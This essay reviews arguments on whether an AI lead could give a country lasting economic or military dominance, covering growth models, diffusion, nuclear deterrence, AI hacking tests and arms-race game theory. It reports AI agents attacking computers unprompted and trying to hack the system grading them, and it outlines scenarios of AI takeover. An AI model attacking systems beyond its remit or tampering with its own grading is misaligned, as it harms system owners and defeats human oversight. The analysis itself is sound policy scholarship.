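Davidson makes a similar prediction with a shorter argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). For most of recent history, large economies have grown exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. Once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work, a country can turn its output directly into more workers, which produce more output. Davidson expects growth to become superexponential, meaning the growth rate keeps rising. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

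In Davidson's simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy. If two countries do not trade and one starts twice as large as the other, the larger will be 3 times the size of the smaller by the time it has doubled, and 11 times the size by the time it has grown tenfold. Size alone produces this gap, since neither country has invented anything that the other lacks. A country that got far enough ahead in this way would produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

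Countries that trade with each other grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries would outgrow it if they traded among themselves. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies already have together. Davidson thinks that an AI lead could also take the United States past half by itself, to about 70%, if it gained as much as Britain did in the Industrial Revolution, when Britain's share rose eightfold. An eightfold rise in the American share would exceed 100%, so the comparison makes sense only as an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's.

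No country can make everything it needs, and leaving the world's chip supply chain would be very costly. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and if its economy soon doubled every year, it would recover quickly. It might not need to carry out a threat to leave, since its trading partners would know that they had more to lose in the long run.

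Davidson takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. They can copy physical products as well as software, since anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. If American AI firms compete for customers, they will sell their systems to German manufacturers, whose workers will use them to learn how to build robots. Those robots will then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban many profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer for a time. Davidson thinks a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version of this effort is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to shut out authoritarian states.

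Such a bloc would have to stay united. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and members who foresee this may refuse to form the bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could keep the bloc united, and that a single country can stop its own regions from breaking away. The reply seems more convincing for one country than for an alliance, but only an alliance already produces more than half of world output.

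Even a temporary technological lead could bring permanent dominance if the leading country used it to claim resources that nobody owns, such as the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could stay dominant after losing its technological lead. Other countries would have strong reasons to resist before that happened, but Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of the analysis.

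Davidson considers it plausible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a near-monopoly on the best AI. Then, before a rival caught up, it would have to turn perhaps a trillion dollars' worth of factories and machines into more than the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. If it had nine months, its factories and machines would have to double every month. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI they would take about a year to double, though a software intelligence explosion might shorten that.

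### The case for slow diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks these arguments focus on the wrong kind of lead. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the countries that came out ahead in past industrial revolutions spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies, but did not necessarily monopolise the newest inventions. According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he bases this on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. In the late nineteenth century, for instance, Germany led the world in much of chemistry, but the United States trained many more ordinary mechanical engineers and brought new machine tools into many more factories.

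Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that a country's ability to spread technology can be a better predictor of its long-run growth than its ability to innovate. Ding expects countries to work AI into their economies gradually, over decades, according to a South China Morning Post interview reproduced in the blog post *China vs. USA* (2026). RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a "diffusion marathon" and recommends a national strategy for adoption. On this view, having the best model a few months earlier has little effect on which economy is larger in 2050.

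The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the argument for AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect people and organisations to limit how quickly it changes the economy. Electric motors did little for factory productivity for decades, until owners rebuilt their factories around them. Hospitals, banks and courts have even stronger reasons to be slow, because their mistakes can kill or ruin people. Narayanan and Kapoor still consider AI important. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

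Their position has since moved closer to that of people who expect very fast progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the speed of social change, but they think reform can remove the obstacles. If AI finds drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, for example, they want to know how to make trials faster. This suggests that a country could also gain a lasting lead over another with equally good AI by reforming its hospitals, building rules and schools much sooner.

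One reply to this view is that AGI could do much of the work of adoption itself. A factory owner in 1900 had to find engineers who understood electric motors, whereas an AI system could redesign the factory, write the software and train the staff. One country could also pull ahead without changing its whole economy if AI spread quickly through the industries that make chips, robots and power plants. New factories and power plants would still need permits. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, offers a weaker reply, suggesting that people like the essay it responds to mainly because they want it to be true, which is not evidence that the essay is wrong.

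Analysts also dispute whether rivals can copy the leader. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI has no finish line and that competitors will reproduce any AGI, noting that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The comparison has a weakness, because the atomic bomb did not help American scientists do better research, whereas having the best AI might. *Decisive Economic Advantage* adds that equal models do not guarantee equal economies. When DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, appeared to match American models at a fraction of the cost, many people concluded that leads in AI would not last. Sytsma answers that a cheap and capable model does not give its maker's country more data centres or more firms that use AI.

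Sytsma and Ding agree that using AI matters as well as inventing it, but they differ on what this means for China. Sytsma thinks China's record of building and deploying at scale could give it an advantage even without the best models. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding called it an illusion that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, and described China as a fast follower. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that neither the United States nor China will necessarily gain the most economically from AI, even though they build the best models.

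The RAND model's income equation includes the technology gap directly, so it assumes that a better AI system raises the leading country's income even if that country uses AI no more widely than the follower. This assumption is the central point of disagreement. Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a very capable model in a company's data centre adds little to national income until hospitals, shops and factories change how they work. If the technology gap counted only to the extent that people used the technology, far fewer of the explosion runs would reach a 100-fold gap within 20 years. Slow adoption would then limit the gap as slow capital growth does in the model, but much more strongly.

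### What AI has done for growth so far

AI has barely changed the size of the American economy so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, the construction and equipment had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the increase was about 0.6%. Both figures measure the effect of higher spending and exclude any gain from AI making workers more productive, which Furman thinks is beginning but calls "debatable and not large".

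In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board similarly find that AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but most of the speedup came before generative AI had spread. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The team, which did most of its analysis in June, still expects large and lasting gains later.

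Other estimates are larger. In November, EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* reported one by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. Any estimate depends heavily on how it treats imports. According to Furman, data-centre spending has risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that pays for equipment from abroad, which adds nothing to American output. Furman's estimate is the better guide to how much richer AI has made the country, because it subtracts imports and accounts for the effect of higher interest rates on other investment.

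Hardware spending gives some support to the reinvestment route. America spends about 2.5% of GDP a year on data centres and the equipment in them, and Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) projects an average of 3.63% from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway or telecoms booms took. Sytsma based the range for μ on extra spending of between 0.3% and 10% of GDP, and a build-out of this size falls well within those limits. But the loop in the model starts with income that AI has already earned, whereas much of today's spending depends on investors' hopes of future income. If investors lose hope, the spending could stop before the loop begins. The boom also has a downside at home, where Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

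Sytsma and Davidson both start from AI that can do all human work, which does not yet exist, so small gains in 2026 do not refute them. Those small gains are evidence against the view that better models will raise national income almost at once. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) take an intermediate position, that AI will sort stronger states from weaker ones, but perhaps more slowly than some enthusiasts claim. An early sign of a lasting economic lead would be productivity growing faster in the leading country than in the follower, year after year, even though firms in both could use models of similar quality. Neither Furman nor the Federal Reserve team finds a US productivity gain large enough to make that comparison very informative yet.

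## How an AI lead could become a military advantage

An AI lead could change the military balance before it changes national income, because a government can use a new weapon without waiting for hospitals and shops to reorganise around AI. Sytsma and Davidson leave war out of their growth models, but other writers have asked whether the country with the best AI could defeat its rivals or coerce them without fighting.

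### Decisive strategic advantage

In the most extreme case, an AI lead could become what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination. Whoever used it could create a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. The decision-maker could be a government, an alliance or an AI system pursuing its own goals.

A lead in AI brings a military advantage only if it is large enough, the leader can turn it into usable force, and rivals have no effective answer. Bostrom judges the size of the lead by comparing the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between competing projects. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. With gaps like these, a takeoff lasting days would probably be over before any rival's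 began, while one lasting decades would probably leave several projects close together.

Bostrom lists skills that a superintelligent system could use to gain power, including planning, persuasion, hacking and inventing technology. Hacking and persuasion need little new equipment, because the computers and people they act on already exist. But a new weapon, however well designed, gives no advantage until factories have produced it in quantity.

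A decisive weapon does not always let a country dominate others, and the United States did not dominate the world while it alone had atomic bombs. It had only a few dozen bombs as late as 1948, the Soviet army occupied half of Europe, and American leaders did not want another war. Bostrom replies that doubt and internal disagreement would hold back a superintelligent AI less than they hold back a government. His argument is stronger for an AI that acts for itself than for a government that uses AI, since presidents and generals would still have to agree on what to do with it.

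### Wonder weapons and slower shifts

Mitre (2025) gave a US Senate subcommittee a less sweeping account in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, which draws on a paper written with Predd. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a large advantage, or it might change the balance of power more gradually. It might also teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons, or act as an independent agent beyond human control. The race to build AGI might make the world less stable before anyone succeeds.

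Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack on computer networks so thorough that the victim cannot hit back in the same way. Such a strike would be a serious military advantage but not a decisive one in Bostrom's sense, because a country that could no longer hack its enemy could still fire missiles.

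The more gradual change would come from armed forces that use AI widely. Mitre mentions that this could affect the contests between hiding and finding, precision and quantity, and central and local command. For example, better analysis of sensor data would help the side searching, while cheap autonomous drones would help the side that relies on numbers. Mitre thinks military history shows that adopting a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough, which is close to Ding's view of economic power. An AI leader that buys weapons slowly could therefore lose its advantage to a follower that buys them quickly.

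The political scientist James Fearon considers both kinds of change too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) covers superintelligence as well as AGI. He doubts that AI will give one great power a decisive advantage over another because both would still have nuclear weapons. He worries more about individuals and small groups who might use AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

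### Nuclear weapons as the hardest test

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could threaten the enemy's population, so size and wealth mattered a great deal. A nuclear missile can reach a city even if the army defending it is undefeated, and a country can still launch one after its own army has lost. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. If he is right, even the 100-fold economic gap in Sytsma's extreme simulations would not let the leader safely conquer a nuclear-armed follower.

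Nuclear powers can still fight over lesser stakes. Fearon compares such a conflict to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it has the weaker army.

A country leading in AI could escape retaliation only by destroying its rival's weapons before launch or intercepting them in flight. AI might help with both. Submarines and mobile launchers survive mainly because the enemy does not know where they are, and AI that combined data from many sensors might find them. A cyberattack might cut the links between the rival's leaders and its weapons, or damage the weapons themselves. Missile defence would then have to stop only the weapons that were left. If the rival had 200 warheads, a first strike that destroyed 90% of them would leave 20, and a defence that stopped 80% of those would let 4 through.

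Four warheads could still kill millions of people, so the attacker needs a nearly perfect strike. If it had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would destroy all ten only about 60% of the time. The defender can also make the search harder by adding decoys or moving submarines to protected waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining so much incomplete and misleading sensor data may be beyond any computer.

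Missile defence has similar problems, since decoys are cheap and hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably. A country could also deliver nuclear weapons by means other than missiles. It can guard against cyberattack by disconnecting its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from other networks. Fearon adds that an attack on communications would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

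Even a leading country with all the necessary equipment could not be sure it would work. Nobody can rehearse a strike on an enemy's submarines, and thousands of steps would have to go right the first time. An AI system could estimate the odds of success from simulations, but there are no data from real strikes to check the estimate against. If it were wrong, the country could lose its own cities.

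New sensors, interceptors and submarines also take years to produce, and armed forces then have to learn to use them. A leader with enough robots might shorten this delay, as in Davidson's faster scenarios. The delay does not always help the follower, which needs factories for its own countermeasures. The follower could probably add decoys or disconnect a network fairly quickly, but a new class of submarine can take more than a decade. Whether it can respond in time depends largely on how early it notices the danger.

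Fearon makes a strong case that AI will not soon make a nuclear first strike safe, but he admits he doesn't know what anyone could do about AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons. His argument also applies only to countries that have such weapons, and just nine do. An AI lead could matter much more against the others, which rely on allies or conventional forces. Drones have already helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

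In conventional war, Fearon expects better targeting to favour defenders, because attackers are exposed as they cross the ground. But he accepts that one side might be able to shut down the other's command networks while keeping its own free of intruders. That could greatly strengthen an attack, at least in the short run.

### Hacking as the nearest evidence

Researchers can test an AI cyberattack on a simulated network, unlike a nuclear first strike. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built a harder test called Zero Energy, which uses a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in.

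In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy test network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 out of 12 times and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months on the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, an attacker's main difficulty would be getting access to the model.

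*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack on a well-defended organisation. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, and no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. The network was small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

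AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives a model this rating if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when told only the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested the model on real software and hardware, reports more mixed results. Success on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any "Elite" ones. A great power's military command network is probably much harder to break into than Zero Energy.

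The speed at which AI hacking improves matters more for the balance between states than any single test result. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about seven months after it reported Mythos Preview's partial success on a much weaker network. If Chinese models are also about seven months behind American ones in hacking, the United States has a model that reliably breaks into a hardened network when China's can only sometimes break into a weak one.

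The advantage might not last long, because the follower would have a similar model by the middle of 2027. But AISI, which earlier found that the gap was narrowing for open-weight models, cautions that this doesn't show whether those models will match the latest jumps.

Better software around a model can make up for some of its weaknesses. The defence contractor Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). A cheap software add-on then closed the gap. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in cyber threats, but the result is a reason to doubt that a lead in models alone gives an equal lead in hacking.

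Defenders can use AI as well. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. Some of these repairs may remove flaws that a government was secretly saving for a war. But an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders can.

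The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributes this largely to widely available hacking tools and cheap access to capable models, and the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. These attacks look more like Mitre's problem of nonexperts with dangerous tools than like a wonder weapon that one state controls.

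Hacking could even make governments more cautious about starting a war. A general who suspects that an enemy has got into the army's systems cannot be confident that a complicated operation will work. Fearon thinks this could make war slightly less likely if both sides were about equally vulnerable to hacking.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Discoveries about encryption have given the US government important knowledge before other governments had it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government. They are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and should also withstand quantum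 computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

Two days earlier, the NCSC's chief technology officer had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain learned of it from the United States through classified channels. For a time, the US government therefore knew about weaknesses in systems that other countries may rely on, and could decide which allies to tell. A government in that position can protect its own systems first and might also be able to read other countries' messages, but the companies have not revealed how much an attacker could do in practice.

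Reading a rival's messages would help in a crisis or a war, but it would not destroy any missiles. Fearon suggests that countries could protect their most important military communications by combining strong encryption with random codes printed on paper. The advantage may also be brief. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could do the same, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". The warning to replace old encryption was also public, so every rival government received it. Anyone who wanted to exploit the weaknesses for years would have had good reason to keep them secret.

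### Acting on an advantage that may never arrive

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. Officials and companies then issued warnings that even security experts struggled to interpret. People reacted before they knew what the news meant. Bitcoin plunged, cybersecurity shares soared, and a US official eventually assured the public that nobody was draining their bank accounts and that they did not need to hoard food.

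Governments could make the same kind of mistake about a military threat. Mitre told the senators that what countries believe about AGI could become as important as the technology. Karl Mueller similarly argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that stability depends on what leaders believe and expect. Suppose an intelligence service reports that a rival's AI will be able to find all of its own country's submarines within a year. The report may be wrong, but by the time the government knows, it may be too late to respond.

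The government might therefore build more warheads, put its forces on higher alert, let local commanders fire without orders from the capital, or even consider attacking first. More warheads and looser control make retaliation more certain, but they also make an accidental or mistaken launch more likely, and the rival may respond in kind. According to Fearon, a similar fear of American missile defences appears to have helped lead Russia to build Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences cannot stop. Yet American defences are far too small to stop a full Russian attack.

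The leading country could also misjudge its strength. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear attack is unlikely even if a government believes its chances have improved, because the risks would still be enormous. He sees more danger in a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

A leader would find it hard to calm such fears, because proving that it had no wonder weapon would require letting rivals inspect its most secret projects. In a video for RAND, Mitre advised the US government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". That is reasonable advice for a defence ministry, but it would do little to reassure Beijing.

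Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and argues that a faster, more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage answers that competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. The leading companies are moving fast now, but they keep their strongest models, and much of the evidence about them, to themselves.

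## Why states race, and whether they are racing now

A government that fears a rival's AI project may speed up its own, which gives the rival a reason to speed up too. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With AI the two are very hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair or exploit them, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is being used to design medicines or plan cyberattacks.

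One example is the chip controls that the United States introduced partly to keep its technology out of Chinese weapons. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the controls of 2022 and 2023, along with earlier measures against Huawei, led Beijing to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. Before 2023, Nvidia held at least 90% of China's AI chip market. In 2025, Chinese-made chips had 41%. Chan thinks the controls slow Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. If so, the United States has gained a few years of safety but may later face a rival that chip controls can no longer hold back.

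### How rivals push each other to cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

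A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution helps a team in the race as much as one extra unit of capability, so a high µ means that capability matters more than taking risks.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e = 1, so each team values the other's success at nothing. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by lowering its own to just under 0.3. It would then have almost a 30% chance of success, which it would prefer to losing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where the follower could win only by taking no precautions and would gain nothing. The chance of disaster is then 80%.

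In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the hostility, e, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, a lead of 0.8 would reduce the risk to 20%. With the original lead of 0.2, halving the hostility would reduce the risk to 60%.

The model's formulas also give the average risk across all the capabilities that the teams might have. With µ = 2, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
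|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk. When all capabilities are public, a larger field makes it more likely that some team is close behind the leader. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, each of n teams has a 1-in-n chance of winning. Adding teams therefore makes each one less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, so it takes fewer precautions.

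Information raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every situation. A team that learns it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close will drop precautions it would otherwise have kept. Close races are more common than races in which every team is weak, so public information is especially harmful when skill matters a lot. With two fully hostile teams and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% if each team knows only its own capability and 9.7% if all capabilities are public.

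There are exceptions. If skill matters little and hostility is moderate (µ and e both 0.5), two teams face a lower risk with public information (67% rather than 78%). When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

These results conflict with Sarah Kreps's argument, in her collection with colleagues, that a more open race would be safer. But Kreps worries that governments will misjudge each other in a crisis, and the model contains no crises or attacks. Openness could both make a surprise attack less likely and encourage developers to skip tests.

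The model also assumes that precautions only cause delay. In practice, some safety work makes AI more useful, for example by making agents follow instructions more reliably, and a company can do that work without falling behind. The percentages are therefore best read as showing only the direction of each factor's effect.

### When shared danger makes restraint possible

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that everyone wants to win. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), written for RAND, Philip Root asks when the United States and China would choose to compete at all. His simplest game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each country chooses once whether to cooperate or to sabotage the other. Each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it, even though both economies would grow more if both countries cooperated.

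Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, each of which strengthens the incentive to compete. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, or AI systems with goals their designers did not intend. The two rivals might then work together to keep the most dangerous systems from spreading.

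*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models how shared danger can change the outcome. Two countries each choose to develop AGI cautiously or to accelerate. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

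For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 25%, the expected payoffs are:

| Choices | Small danger (c = 1) | Large danger (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When the danger is small, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both were cautious. When the danger is large, each country does better by matching its rival: caution yields 6 rather than 5 against a cautious rival, and accelerating yields 3 rather than 1 against an accelerating one. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are then both stable, and the countries' expectations decide which one occurs. The danger is large enough for this when c exceeds (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is 2 in this example.

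These payoffs also determine how much a country must trust its rival for restraint to make sense. At c = 3, a country should stay cautious only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. At c = 10, a likelihood above one-fifth is enough. Greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier if both governments believe in the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that the governments agree about the danger, but one that considers the warnings exaggerated would act as if c were small.

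The case for joining a race is probably weaker than the model implies. In the model, both countries face the same danger whether one of them accelerates or both do. If two careless projects were more dangerous than one, a country would have some reason to stay cautious even while its rival raced.

Root's result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition usually helps rivals cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. In Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI could arrive in any round and end the game, which may explain the result. Suppose the countries commit to a strategy in advance and c = 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is stable only if a cautious country gains at least 0.11 more per round from ordinary AI than it would by accelerating alone. At 50%, it must gain at least 1 more. Governments that think AGI is close would therefore find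 restraint harder, which is a reason to expect very fast progress to intensify a race.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint. This is compatible with the older model's warning about information, which concerns how close rivals are to each other, not whether they are taking precautions. Caution is safer for a country that knows its rival is taking precautions, but riskier if it also learns that the rival is close behind. Ideally, an inspector would confirm the precautions without revealing how advanced the project is.

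### Losing control of AI

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and people cannot stop them. Racing makes this more likely because a developer that fears falling behind will be tempted to skip some of the slow work of testing a model, finding out why it misbehaves and correcting it. The danger grows if AI systems do the research, since a model with an undetected fault could help build its successor while people have less and less time to check each generation.

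Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that this danger is now close enough to justify slowing down. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also described an incident involving the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers without being asked to and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

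The incident is evidence that today's agents can act against their developers' wishes. It is weaker evidence about racing, because a developer without competitors might have made the same mistake. But Amodei blames commercial competition for making such risks worse, and says similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

One answer to the problem is that a careful developer with a secure lead could slow down without being overtaken. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since the leader in it takes every precaution if its lead is at least e. Amodei also relies on this argument, and thinks that an extra year or two spent making AI safer could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

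But a leading American developer's closest competitor is usually another American developer, so an American lead of several months over China does not give either company room to slow down alone. Amodei therefore wants companies in democracies to coordinate, with government help where the law makes this difficult.

Measures that widen the lead may also increase hostility. In the model, a larger lead makes the leader more careful only if it grows proportionally more than hostility does. For example, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 when hostility (e) is 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it doubles its lead by cutting off its rival's supply of chips, and this also doubles hostility, its safety level is still 0.5.

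### Is China racing to AGI?

American officials speak as though there were a race. In a clip played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". R. David Edelman, a former White House official, replies that American politicians often use the race to justify policies after the fact. He thinks competition is more deeply embedded in Chinese policy.

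The idea of an AI race has a traceable history in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites reporting that linked the 2022 chip controls to a few officials with shared backgrounds. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published their model. The controls came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, after which officials became more concerned about AGI. Because of these origins, American policy is weak evidence of what China wants, though the idea may still be right.

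Kyle Chan says on the podcast that China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means that its leaders take AI very seriously but mainly want to use it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. In his testimony, Chan describes several races that matter more to China than the race to AGI. Chinese companies are competing to get more from each chip, to get developers everywhere to adopt their free models, and to put AI into cars, drones and robots. The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

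China may have chosen these races partly because it cannot afford the race to AGI. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's choice to both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. If priorities are the main reason, China might stay in the same races even with plenty of chips, but if constraints are, it could turn towards AGI as soon as its own chipmakers caught up.

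The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, disagrees with Chan about China's priorities. Its *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* reports that Beijing and other provinces had begun to include AGI in local programmes by 2020, and that the national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 contains targets linked to it. Chan cites the same plan as evidence that China wants to spread AI through its economy. The two readings could both be right if, as Jamestown thinks, Chinese leaders see frontier research and wide adoption as supporting each other. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found that Chinese scientific papers support China's public claim to be working towards AGI. But research papers show what scientists are trying to do, and a government can fund such work without making it central to its strategy.

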